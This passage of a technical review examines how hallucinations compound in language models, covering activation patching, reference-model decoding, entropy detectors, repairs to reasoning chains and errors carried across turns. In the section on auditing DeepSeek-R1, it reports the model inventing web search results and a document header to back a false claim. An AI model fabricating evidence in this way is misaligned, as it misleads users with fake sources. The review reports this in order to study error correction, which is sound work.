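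The edit requires the right answer in advance, and a monitor that had the answer could insert all of it, as Sadi and colleagues did. The result is therefore a reason to replace a whole claim and not just its opening. Ruscio and Thompson scored only the short answer, so they did not measure effects on later claims. (An earlier version of their paper contained an error in reading the final state, and they have withdrawn its conclusion that this edit almost never works on some models.)

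They also used activation patching. For every token, each layer of a transformer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A researcher records activations during one run, copies some of them to the same place in another run and lets the second run continue. If the output changes, the copied activations carried information that influences it.

Ruscio and Thompson used 18 to 45 questions per model that the model answered correctly under one phrasing but not another. About three quarters of the way through the layers, they copied activations at the last prompt token from the successful phrasing into the failing one. This made the correct token the model's top prediction in 55.6 to 88.9 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 12 percent when the activations came from a different question. One well-chosen change inside the model is therefore often enough to replace a wrong word before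 it enters the text.

### Patching a run that has already gone wrong

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, patched runs after the first token. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 28-layer model, completed each of 61 unfinished sentences 20 times at temperature 0.7, and a program sorted the completions by searching them for listed right and wrong answers. After "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", the model correctly named Naypyidaw three times and incorrectly named Yangon 17 times.

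For each of 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated. Comparing completions of the same prompt controls for the difficulty of the question, because they differ only in random sampling. But most of these prompts are unlike a normal request for facts. Twelve contain a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe", and eight are about something that does not exist.

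Correct and hallucinated runs usually diverged right after the first generated token. The prompts make this likely, since the first token after "a city called" is already part of the answer. In a biography, the equivalent point is the start of a false claim, which may come several paragraphs in.

Akarlar then patched runs on eight of the prompts, three times each, so each patching percentage is based on 24 runs. For correction, Akarlar copied one layer's activations at the newest token from a correct run into a hallucinated one and counted how often the completion became correct. For corruption, Akarlar copied them from a hallucinated run into a correct one.

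| Patch | Hallucinated runs corrected | Correct runs corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| First generated token, best layer for each direction | 33.3% (8 of 24) | 87.5% (21 of 24) |
| First generated token, average of all 28 layers | 16.0% | 68.5% |
| Layer 20, first generated token only | 29.2% (7 of 24) | 58–67% |
| Layer 20, third generated token only | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 58–67% |
| Layer 20, one token, repeated in another test | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 58.3% (14 of 24) |
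| Layer 20, four tokens in a row | 33.3% (8 of 24) | 75.0% (18 of 24) |

Akarlar concludes that models start hallucinating easily but have difficulty stopping, so a single correction works only at the start and a later one must continue for several tokens. Corruption worked about equally well at every step.

The counts are too small to support the conclusion about timing. Three of the tests included the same condition, patching layer 20 at the first generated token, and it corrected five, seven and three runs out of 24. Corrections fell from seven to three when the patch moved from the first token to the third, and rose from three to eight when four tokens were patched. Both changes are about as large as the variation between repeats of one condition.

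Picking the best of 28 layers also inflates the result. If every layer had a true correction rate of 16 percent, and the layers varied independently, there would be about a 55 percent chance that at least one corrected eight or more of 24 runs. Akarlar calls the best-layer results exploratory and recommends at least 100 runs per condition, with the layers chosen in advance.

Much of the corruption that Akarlar reports probably reflects how often the model gets such prompts wrong anyway. Before the model writes anything, a correct run and a hallucinated run have identical activations because they share a prompt, so a patch at that point changes nothing. Yet Akarlar included that step and reports 58 to 67 percent corruption at all steps. Over all 27 prompts, 55 percent of the 540 unpatched completions were hallucinated. Akarlar ran controls only for correction, where unpatched runs were right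 10.4 percent of the time (5 of 48), so the contrast between easy corruption and hard correction remains unproven.

Akarlar also measured whether a patch changed the answer, not whether it prevented further false claims, which is what early correction is supposed to do. A completion that began "Yangon. It is the largest city in Myanmar", for example, counted as hallucinated because of its first word, though the next sentence is true.

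Even if internal edits do work less well the later they come, that would not show that a text repair must come as early. When a model writes a new token, each layer reads a stored record of the earlier tokens. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, points out that an internal edit lasts only if it changes something later steps read from that record. A patch at layer 20 can at most change one token's record in the layers above, while the layers below still hold the record of the wrong word. Replacing the word in the text and generating again from that point changes the record in every layer.

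### Steering later words and leaving the error in place

Chakrabarti intervened over the rest of the answer without removing the first false claim. His method runs a stronger model, usually from the same family, alongside the one writing the answer. For each candidate token x, it calculates their disagreement,

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x),

where p_M is the probability from the model writing the answer and p_O the probability from the stronger reference model. A positive value means that the writing model rates the token too highly by the reference model's standard. The average of δ over the writing model's own choices, written μ, measures how far the two models disagree overall. The variance of δ measures how much that disagreement differs from one token to another. Chakrabarti calls this variance "decoding risk" and argues that it causes later errors.

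At selected steps, the method replaces p_M with

q(x) ∝ p_M(x) exp( −λ (δ(x) − μ)² + ν δ(x) ).

The squared term makes a token less likely the further its disagreement is from the average, in either direction. The constant λ sets how much the variance shrinks, for example to half its former value, and ν keeps the average at μ, so the two models get no closer on average.

For example, suppose a biography of Ilse Varga has reached the words "born in". The writing model gives "Graz" a probability of 50 percent, "Pécs" 30 percent and "1931" 20 percent, and the reference model gives them 20, 60 and 20 percent. The disagreements are 0.92, −0.69 and 0, with an average of 0.25. Halving the variance changes the writing model's probabilities to 33, 8 and 59 percent. Graz, the wrong town, becomes less likely, but so does Pécs, the right one, because the two models disagree about both. Chakrabarti accepts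 this drawback because a method that removed only the harmful disagreements would leak the reference model's answer.

The reference model has to score every step, but the formula takes effect only when the writing model gives unusually low probability to the token the reference model prefers, and then for two tokens at a time. It took effect on 16 to 48 tokens in answers of about 255 tokens. The table gives the share of false claims in the rest of the answer, on prompts from LongFact++.

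| Model | Reference model | Without the method | With the method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | 37.4% | 21.9% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 34.6% | 12.8% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | 21.9% | 8.8% | 60% |
| OLMo-3-7B | OLMo-3.1-32B | 60.6% | 39.4% | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4% | 21.6% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.7% | 11.9% | 74% |

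The 95 percent interval for the drop excludes zero for every model, although the Qwen and OLMo results come from only 20 to 23 answers each. Length hardly changed, and the number of claims changed by less than 10 percent. Increasing the variance did not help the Qwen and OLMo models, which is some evidence that the reduction in variance was responsible. (On the Llama models, a limit in the program turned the intended increase into a reduction.)

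Chakrabarti tried several strengths and starting points and reports the best combination for each model. He calls the figures a ceiling because he chose the combinations after seeing the results, and because a system without a stronger model could not detect the disagreement or apply the formula.

In many deployments it would be simpler to let the stronger model write the answer. However, the stronger model's accuracy does not fully explain the gains. On LongFact++ as a whole, about 39 percent of the claims by Llama-3.1-8B lacked support, but when it served as the reference for the two smaller Llama models, their rates of unsupported claims fell to 22 and 12 percent. The ordinary runs used unrestricted sampling at temperature 1, so simply lowering the temperature might remove some of the same errors, but Chakrabarti does not test this.

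His method shows that later false claims can become rarer while the first one stays in the text, but it tests timing only loosely. Each intervention began at most two tokens after the models diverged and recurred whenever they diverged again. The divergence also tends to come several tokens before the words the checker marks as false, so in some answers the method may have altered the first false claim.

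### Acting only between two false claims

A second experiment by Chakrabarti separates the first error from the intervention more clearly. He took answers in which two consecutive claims were false, kept the text up to the end of the first, and applied the formula only to the tokens between the two. He then ran a new check on whether the next claim was still false. In seven models at two strengths, with 15 to 31 cases each, the method prevented 21 to 60 percent of the second false claims.

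Here the comparison rate is 100 percent because he selected only pairs whose second claim was false. A fresh attempt alone would therefore remove some of the errors, as in the repair experiment by Sadi and colleagues. Chakrabarti's clustering data for mixed answers suggest that it would remove about half of them for Qwen3-8B.

| Model | Prevented with variance cut to half | Prevented with variance cut to three quarters | Rough expectation from a fresh attempt |
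|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21% | 28% | 32% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50% | 52% | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 39% | 50% |

The figures in the last column are probably too high, because the selected pairs come disproportionately from topics on which the model often makes errors. Even so, the method does not clearly beat a fresh attempt. In six of the seven models, the weaker setting also prevented more errors than the stronger one, which is odd if the method works by narrowing the variance. A control that only redrew the next claim would settle the question, but Chakrabarti does not report one.

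### Follow-on errors give a weaker signal

Early correction needs a detector, and many detectors rely on the model's own uncertainty. One common measure is semantic entropy. A program samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and calculates

−Σ p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the share of the samples in group c. The value is zero if every sample means the same thing and rises as they spread over more groups, so a high value suggests that the model is guessing.

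Chakrabarti adapted the measure to single claims. For each false claim, he took 25 other answers to the same prompt, and a language-inference model judged whether each one supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The claim's score is the entropy over these three groups. He compared the score of the first false claim in an answer with the scores of the false claims that followed it, up to the next true one.

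| Model | Score of first false claims | Score of follow-on false claims | Number of first / follow-on claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 / 4,588 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 / 2,754 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 / 2,110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 / 1,448 |

Follow-on errors scored 28 to 34 percent lower than first errors, and there were nearly four times as many of them. A detector with a threshold just low enough to catch first errors would therefore miss many follow-on errors. If it misses the first error, it has more chances to catch a later one, but the signal for each is weaker on average.

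The scores may be low because the other answers don't mention the claim, even if the model did not become confident. Suppose one answer says that the register of Graz Cathedral records Ilse Varga's baptism, and none of the 25 other answers mentions a baptism. All 25 fall into the "neither" group, so the score is zero. An invented detail that builds on an earlier error is especially likely to be absent from the other answers. A detector that counted supporting answers would find none and could still flag the claim. Chakrabarti also gives no scores for true claims, so the table can't show how well the measure separates true claims from false ones at either position.

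A detector that uses the model's uncertainty about its next token has even less time. That uncertainty jumped at the start of the first false claim and lost half of its increase within one token. The variance in disagreement with the reference model took three to five tokens to lose half of its increase. A monitor that runs only at the end of each sentence should use the highest uncertainty in the sentence, because the latest value will usually be back near normal.

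The activations at the end of a prompt provide an earlier but cruder warning. In Akarlar's study, they predicted how often the model would hallucinate on a prompt, with a correlation of 0.78 across all 61 prompts but close to zero among the 22 about invented things. The activations mostly distinguished kinds of prompt, so a monitor could use them to choose which answers to watch but not to identify which claim will be false.

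### Separating repairs from runs that would have recovered anyway

Some wrong runs improve on a second attempt without any repair, which matters when comparing methods. Huang's review of 116 works recommends counting corrections separately from regressions, which are right answers that the method makes wrong. It also recommends giving each method the same budget of tokens or time, because a method that can return to an error gets chances to fix it that ordinary generation doesn't.

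A paired test would measure how much early correction helps. For each of many answers, the researcher compares the continuations with and without the repair, using the same random draws for both. Each pair falls into one of four groups: right both times, wrong both times, right only with the repair, or right only without it. Answers that are right both times would have recovered anyway. The benefit of the repair is the number of pairs that are right only with it minus the number that are right only without it, divided by the total number of pairs.

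In Akarlar's best correction result, eight of 24 patched runs were correct. At the unpatched rate of 10.4 percent, two or three of the 24 would have been correct without the patch. Because the patched and unpatched runs were not paired, the results can't show which runs those were, or how many correct runs the patch made incorrect.

Even with identical random draws, an edited answer can improve by chance, because a small change to one token can change everything after it. The test therefore needs a third continuation, after an edit of similar size that should not help. Akarlar made such an edit by copying activations from one hallucinated run into another. This corrected three of 24 runs, about the same share as with no patch. Chakrabarti used the same random draws with and without his formula but had no such control edit.

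### Whether the window closes

None of these experiments shows a point after which correction stops working. The evidence for a narrow window comes from Akarlar's study of one small model, where the number of corrected runs dropped from seven to three. Peng and colleagues saw similar improvements in captions whether they repaired the second sentence or the third. Chakrabarti's results suggest that repeated intervention later in an answer can also reduce false claims, but only with a stronger model checking every token.

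If a system can rewind its text, the timing of a repair doesn't affect how the model continues, because the prefix is the same whether the repair comes one token after the false claim or after the answer is complete. Sadi and colleagues made their replacements in finished answers, and a monitor that had made the same replacements immediately would have obtained the same continuations. When a flag comes late, the model has to rewrite the text that followed the error.

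Delay matters more once the reader has seen the text, because the system can then only announce a correction or steer the words that follow. Huang warns that once the model has introduced the wrong person, adjusting word probabilities may only produce a fluent sentence about that person, while going back to an earlier prefix can change who the sentence is about.

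## Correcting a wrong step in a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 write a long chain of reasoning before answering. The chain is part of the prefix, so a false step in it can lead to others. But the model can also return to a step, reject it and replace it. This ability to revise can reduce the need for a monitor, but it also means the model can discard a monitor's correction and go back to its error.

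Most experiments on reasoning score only the final answer. A chain with many downstream errors can still end in the right answer, so these scores do not measure the downstream effect, N₀ − N₁.

### How false claims enter a long chain

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, questioned DeepSeek-R1 about RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet protocols, so that they could check every claim against the documents. R1 answered each question five times. It consistently gave a false answer to 439 simple factual questions, such as which document RFC 3866 replaced. Another 484 questions asked "why" and contained three planted false statements each, and R1 repeatedly failed to correct all three. For comparison, the researchers collected 500 "why" questions that contained no false statements and that R1 always answered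 correctly.

| Average per chain of reasoning | Correct answers | False answers, factual questions | False answers, planted statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| R1's own false claims | 0.7 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Own false claims that R1 kept | 0.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Returns to an earlier step | 4.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Phrases such as "but wait" | 12.7 | 27.9 | 15.8 |

R1 accepted only 26 percent of the planted statements and corrected or rejected the rest. But it also invented false claims, some of them to make sense of the question's false premise, and it kept more of these than of the planted ones. Its own inventions made up about four in five of the falsehoods it accepted.

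Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection reinforces errors because R1 returns to a doubtful claim and becomes more confident in it without new evidence. In one chain, R1 wrote that RFC 3866 concerns email headers, when it is about language tags in a directory protocol. After some hesitation, R1 wrote out supposed web search results, including a document header that confirmed the false title. It then wrongly concluded that RFC 3866 had replaced no earlier document. Like the baptismal record in Ilse Varga's biography, the invented header is false evidence for an earlier false claim.

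The counts in the table are weaker evidence than this example. A model that lacks a fact will probably hesitate more and answer wrongly, even if the hesitation does no harm. The factual questions also differ in kind from the "why" questions in the comparison group. Their chains are longer, so R1 returned to earlier steps about 1.5 times as often per claim, not twice. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they judged the model's confidence by reading the chains, without measuring it.

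### Editing a chain at its first false claim

To test whether correcting the first false sentence in a chain would change the outcome, the same researchers edited 40 chains that had led to false answers. OpenAI's o3 identified that sentence in each chain, and the researchers checked its choice by hand. o3 then wrote a correction in the style of the chain, for example by opening with "Hmm". The researchers inserted the correction before, at or after the false sentence and removed the rest of the chain. R1-14B, a smaller model trained on R1's output, then continued the chain.

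The model incorporated 71.83 percent of the corrections, but only 22.5 percent of cases changed from a false outcome to a true one. Edits made earlier in the chain changed the later reasoning more. In one example, the correction led the model to drop a false claim, but other errors remained and the answer was still wrong. In another, the model rejected the correction at the next step and then introduced a new false claim.

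A gap in R1's knowledge would explain much of this. R1 had repeatedly given false answers to these questions, and its chains contained five to seven false claims each, so correcting one left several others to come. Some questions also contained planted false statements, which editing the chain could not remove. But corrections worked better on those questions than on the plain factual ones, so the planted statements were not the main obstacle.

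The experiment does not show how much the corrections helped because, like the SimpleQA experiment by Sadi and colleagues, it had no control in which the model continued from the unedited text. The 22.5 percent figure may therefore be an overestimate. But the smaller model probably knows less about RFCs than R1 does, so R1 might have made better use of a correction.

### Recovering from planted errors

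In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata measured how often models still reached the right answer after their reasoning was altered. They started from chains that had led nine open models to correct answers, cut each chain at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of its length, and altered the text just before the cut. The alterations included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model that had written the chain then continued it eight times.

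The models recovered from nearly all the alterations, still giving the right answer on most problems in at least five of the eight continuations. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Recovering from some alterations made the reasoning more than three times as long. Paraphrasing the reasoning without changing its content lowered accuracy, apparently because it removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check".

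These results probably overstate how well models recover in ordinary use. The researchers kept only problems that all nine models had solved, so the models were capable of recovering. Some planted errors may also have been harmless. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a new number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The paper's example of a wrong step for this problem sets 500 plus the original equal to 12 less than nine times the original, which is correct and leads to the answer, 64.

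Recovery was much worse when the planted text was a whole line of thought. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues placed such text at the start of the reasoning of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Some of it was a complete wrong solution written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, and some addressed a slightly different or unrelated question. In the worst case, accuracy fell 92 percent relative to its normal level. When the planted text was a short opening on an unrelated question, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest.

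When Yang and colleagues asked about the planted thoughts separately, the models usually recognized the irrelevant ones, but they often failed to recover from the same thoughts in their own reasoning. The models were much worse at recognizing wrong solutions than irrelevant thoughts, and they were also worse at recognizing wrong solutions than at solving the same questions from scratch. A monitor that asks the model to judge its own reasoning would therefore be worst at catching wrong solutions, which are the errors it most needs to catch.

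The researchers also read 30 responses in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after a short irrelevant opening. In 29 of them, the model rechecked its work at least once, but it checked only details of the unrelated problem and never identified that it was solving the wrong one.

The two studies suggest that models can recover more easily from one bad step in otherwise sound reasoning than from a finished wrong solution. That would favour intervening before the model reaches a conclusion. But the studies used different problems and models, so the amount of wrong text may not fully explain the difference.

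### Errors near the start and near the end

In the experiment by von Recum and colleagues, edits near the start of the chain did more damage than later edits. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) also reports that the first step strongly affects the final answer, and that continuing only from good first steps reduced computation by up to 70 percent.

*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports the opposite for Qwen2.5-7B, a model that does not reason at length by default, on school math problems. Wrong numbers planted at the second of four steps lowered accuracy by 14.64 percent, while those planted at the last step lowered it by 51.69 percent. In such a short solution, the last step is more or less the answer, and the model has no room left to check it. A model that writes a long chain may reach its answer well before the end and spend the rest checking it, so a late error does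 less harm.

For monitoring, an error's position matters less than how much of the remaining reasoning uses it and how much room the model has to correct it. In short solutions, a monitor that checks only the beginning would miss the most damaging errors.

### The same error in the user's message

A model can fail to fix an error because it doesn't know better or because it doesn't look. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by presenting the same wrong answer in two places. In one condition it appears as the model's own words, which the model then continues. In the other it appears in the user's message, and the model replies. If A_own and A_user are the shares of right final answers in the two conditions, the "blind spot" is

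1 − A_own / A_user.

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is its own rather than the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time after a user's error and 20 percent of the time after its own has a blind spot of 75 percent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models without a reasoning phase. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to real mistakes in multi-step solutions.

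Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several common collections of training conversations, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while answers in collections written by reasoning models contain dozens. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from a reasoning-model collection reduced its blind spot by 76.0 percent. This supports Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that models rarely take back a claim because their training data contains few examples of it. After an error of its own, the trained model still solved only 36 percent of the school math problems.

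Part of the gap may come from the test itself. A model that receives a user's message has to write something, while a model whose own text already contains an answer can stop there, as it does after the false sum in the paper's example.

### Telling the model to wait

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. The table shows how often models gave the right final answer after an error in their own text, averaged over three test sets.

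| Model | No cue | After "Wait" | Reasoning version of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

The cue brought most of these models close to the performance of their reasoning versions, so often they had only failed to recheck their work. Using the cue requires a way to detect the error but not the right answer, which makes it far easier to deploy than silent replacement.

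Correction works less well against a long wrong argument. Yang and colleagues added "But wait, let me think again" after the thoughts they had planted in the models' reasoning. When those thoughts were a complete wrong solution or a complete solution to a slightly different question, the added sentence raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy. Telling the models in the prompt to look for mistakes had almost no effect, changing accuracy by between −0.05 and +0.02.

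Other attempts to prompt reflection have failed in the same way. *ReFlect* (2026) describes a setup in which Qwen and Llama models had to write a block of reflection every few steps. In more than 90 percent of the blocks, the models wrote only that there were no issues, and the reflection changed one answer in 60 Qwen runs and none in 60 Llama runs. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) studied models that reason about images and also found that asking a model to reflect seldom corrected an early deviation. A cue seems to help most when it comes directly after the error, where a monitor would put it.

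Tsui added cues only after text known to be bad, as did Yang and colleagues. A real monitor will sometimes flag a true claim, and the cue could then lead the model to abandon a correct step, much as Yang and Jia's trained model sometimes withdrew correct answers. Nobody appears to have compared a cue with silent replacement on the same errors.

### Reflection in a fixed format

In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) tested whether a stricter form of reflection would stop a model from justifying its errors. Qwen3-8B had up to five attempts at each of 100 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. After a failed attempt, the model had to name the first error, choose its type from a list of five, and write a rule for the next attempt. The software blocked every token that would break this format. In the comparison condition, the model reflected in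 free text.

The model answered 38 percent of questions correctly with the fixed format and 50 percent without it. It answered 11 questions correctly only with the format and 23 only without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.059). In 96 of the 100 first reflections, the model attributed its error to the formatting of its answer, and on 58 questions it repeated that diagnosis until its attempts ran out. Zhou calls this "structure snowballing" and suggests that following the format left the model too little capacity to find deeper errors.

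Formatting may often have been the actual problem, because the checker required an exact match and rejected "Three" when the expected answer was "three centuries". Zhou acknowledges that this strictness filled the sample with superficial failures.

One of the printed examples also undercuts Zhou's claim that a reflection led to the model's success. The question was which of two bands has more members. The model correctly answered "Lawson" on its second attempt, but the checker marked this as a failure. The next reflection attributed the failure to the model's reading of the paragraphs and favored the other band. The model answered "Lawson" again despite this advice and passed.

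The study provides little evidence about whether early correction stops snowballing, because each attempt starts a new answer instead of repairing the old one, and Zhou scored only the final answers. It shows, however, that telling a model to find its first error does not replace a detector that can find it.

### Whether a planted error resembles the model's own

Planted errors allow controlled experiments, but a model may notice text it would not have written. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured recovery from both planted errors and the models' own. They planted slips such as "3 + 4 = 6" in the reasoning of Qwen3-4B and three R1-distilled models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

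On school math problems, the R1 models rarely corrected the slip in their reasoning. In 55 to 78 percent of cases, their reasoning ended in a wrong result but their final answer was right. They still did this when the researchers hid the question, so they were not just solving the problem again. Qwen3-4B corrected the slip in its reasoning more often, in 42.7 percent of cases on the same problems and 81.9 percent on harder ones. When an R1 model reaches the right answer without correcting the slip, repairing the slip would not change that answer.

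The models rarely recovered in this way from their own errors. Phan and colleagues report a rate of 1.9 percent or less, but this is a share of all questions, including the many on which the reasoning was right. Their figures imply that when the model's own reasoning reached a wrong result, its final answer was right 0 to 11 percent of the time.

That is still far below 55 percent, but the comparison widens the gap in two ways. The models' own errors occurred mostly on problems they found hard, while the planted errors were mainly in problems they could solve. The comparison also counted reasoning as correct if the model fixed its error before the end, so it included only the errors that the model had not fixed.

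Tsui found a similar gap. When he moved errors that models had made and left uncorrected into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. The models may have missed the rest because they lacked the relevant knowledge, though the test cannot confirm this. Zhang and colleagues found much higher rates, but their isolated checks were far easier.

The rate at which models recover from planted errors is therefore a poor estimate of how often they will fix their own. A fairer test would use wrong steps that the model itself sometimes writes on problems it usually solves, and compare its continuations with and without a correction.

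When a monitor corrects a step, the correction is also text that the model did not write. If models readily question a false step from outside, they may question a true one too, and some of the chains that Lu and colleagues edited went wrong this way. The monitor might avoid this by choosing the replacement from the model's own attempts at the step, as Peng and colleagues did with caption sentences, provided one of the attempts is correct.

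## Errors carried across conversation turns and between agents

A false claim can persist beyond the answer that contained it, because each reply in a conversation becomes part of the prefix for the next, and each model in a pipeline builds on text from the one before. Correcting the claim early could limit the damage, since fewer later turns or models would reuse it. The claim may also be easier to find early, before later turns or models restate a false figure as a trend or an opinion that nobody thinks to check. Studies of conversations mostly concern the damage, while the evidence about finding errors comes from pipelines.

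### A false description and the next question

Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models follow their own false descriptions of a picture. In a preliminary study, they asked GPT-4V and two open models to describe images in detail. When a description contained a false claim, they asked the model a question about it, both in the same conversation and in a separate session. The separate session is much like the isolated check that Zhang and colleagues used. On questions that a model got right in the separate session, more than 59 percent of its answers after the description repeated the false claim.

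The main experiment used 4,973 conversations in which ChatGPT had written the false description, so that it implied a wrong answer to the question that followed. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 71.2 percent of the questions correctly when it saw only the image and the question, and 15.0 percent after the false description. Every open model lost at least 31 percentage points. GPT-4V lost only 8.5 points, from 60.5 to 52.0 percent, and sometimes pointed out the error in the description. (Its drop is probably understated, because it refused to answer about 12 percent of the questions asked alone.)

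Both conditions used the same pictures and questions, so question difficulty can't explain the gap. The experiment measures the worst case, because the false statement always concerned what the user asked next. A user who asked about another part of the picture would probably have seen a smaller effect. These models are all old now, and GPT-4V's result already suggested that stronger models would be less affected.

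### Asking the model to look again

*MM-Snowball* extends the test to six turns and 11 models, all but one of them newer. The first two turns ask about objects and details in an image. The third asks about something false as if it were true, for example why an animal that isn't there is running. The fourth refers to the false thing as "it", and the fifth asks the model to draw a conclusion from it. The sixth tells the model to look closely at the image again. GPT-5 compared each reply with a reference answer. The table gives the percentage of correct replies for five of the models on 2,000 dialogues.

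| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.35 | 31.60 | 1.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 33.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.30 | 26.95 | 32.75 | 8.60 | 3.15 | 46.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.25 | 34.95 | 50.95 | 24.25 | 10.60 | 74.40 |
| GPT-5 | 67.95 | 38.95 | 46.70 | 51.85 | 49.35 | 77.80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.05 | 37.45 | 61.25 | 59.45 | 65.15 | 76.35 |

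Most models did badly in the fourth and fifth turns, and all of them improved when told to look again. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 10.6 to 74.4 percent in one turn. The researchers conclude that the models still had the visual evidence and that the false text had only suppressed it. A correction can therefore still work three turns after the false premise, at least when the evidence remains in the model's input.

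The size of the recovery is harder to judge, because each turn asks a different question. Nine of the 11 models did better in the sixth turn than in the first, when nobody had misled them yet, so the last question may be easier. The large drop in the second turn, before the trap, also suggests that the questions differ in difficulty. The dialogue ends at the sixth turn, so the experiment can't show whether a model would later return to the false premise.

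The researchers call the sixth turn guided recovery because the user tells the model where to look. The instruction always followed material known to be bad, as did the word "Wait" in Tsui's experiments, so the design does not show how often the instruction would make a model withdraw a true answer.

Automatic methods achieved much less than this plain instruction. In their own tests, Zhong and colleagues' decoding method, which gives more weight to the image and the current question, removed more than 24 percent of the errors caused by false descriptions. On the six-turn dialogues, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fifth-turn accuracy from 3.15 to only 3.30 percent. The method proposed with *MM-Snowball* reached 3.50 percent. One likely reason is that the fifth-turn question itself contains the false detail, so giving less weight to the earlier conversation does not remove it.

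The dialogues support early correction as a way to limit damage, because a user who waits until the sixth turn has already read several wrong answers. They do not suggest that correction becomes impossible later. The premise they test came from the user, so a model that accepts it may be deferring to the user instead of keeping to its own earlier claim.

### Do errors become resistant to correction?

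Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Shadows in the Attention*. They tested six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, adding text to the prompt over 15 rounds. In one condition the added text was relevant and mostly accurate but contained subtle errors, and in the other it was unrelated or misleading. The rate of hallucinated answers rose, then levelled off after five to seven rounds. Wei and colleagues argue that the models' attention "locks" at about this point and that ordinary corrections in dialogue then stop working.

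The paper reports no attempt to correct a model. Its argument rests on how far the attention pattern moved from the pattern without added text, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. With natural logarithms, this measure cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693. It was already above 0.67 in the first round and settled at 0.691 or 0.692 in all six models. But the added text has no counterpart in the original prompt, so the divergence will approach its maximum as that text grows, whether or not the model could still accept a correction.

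The plateau in hallucinations is weak evidence too. After one round of relevant text, the study already counted 78 to 90 percent of answers as hallucinated, so the rate had little room to rise. An answer counted as hallucinated if any of three automatic tests flagged it, and one of these flagged any name or number missing from the reference answers, even a true one. The scoring may also contain an error. From the seventh round on, all six models have exactly the same score for similarity to the reference answers, 0.8228 with relevant text and 0.8119 with irrelevant text. Six models writing their own answers would not get identical scores. Perhaps the scored text included the added text, which was the same for every model.

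*MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracks unsupported claims through medical cases that unfold over several turns. It has eight versions of each of 90 cases, made by omitting evidence, delaying it, inserting a contradictory statement, or combining these changes. Newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 worked through the cases, and another model judged the transcripts. The changes had little effect on how often the models introduced unsupported claims, but more effect on whether they kept those claims in later turns and reasoned from them, especially when evidence was both missing and delayed.

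An explicit contradiction sometimes made the models more cautious but did not reliably stop unsupported claims from spreading. The contradiction was an inconsistent statement inserted into the patient's record, such as a positive hepatitis B test in a case with negative hepatitis markers. This did not test correction, because nobody told the model which of its own claims was wrong, and the inserted statement could itself be false. The sensible response was to recommend another test.

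On the cases with images, the models detected 73 to 100 percent of the inserted contradictions. Under every condition, they kept a diagnosis that later evidence had undermined on at most 10 percent of the occasions that called for a substantial revision. Each of these figures comes from only 15 cases, and the automatic scoring is doubtful because its scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with human ratings in a check on 440 answers from the wider benchmark. With those limits, Ding and colleagues provide some evidence that an unsupported claim does more damage when the evidence against it comes late, but none that it becomes impossible to correct.

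### A false figure passed through four agents

Many pipelines run several models, called agents, in sequence, each with its own instructions. An agent may see only the text it receives from the previous one, not the original documents. It then can't look at the image again, as the models in the dialogues could, or check a number against its source.

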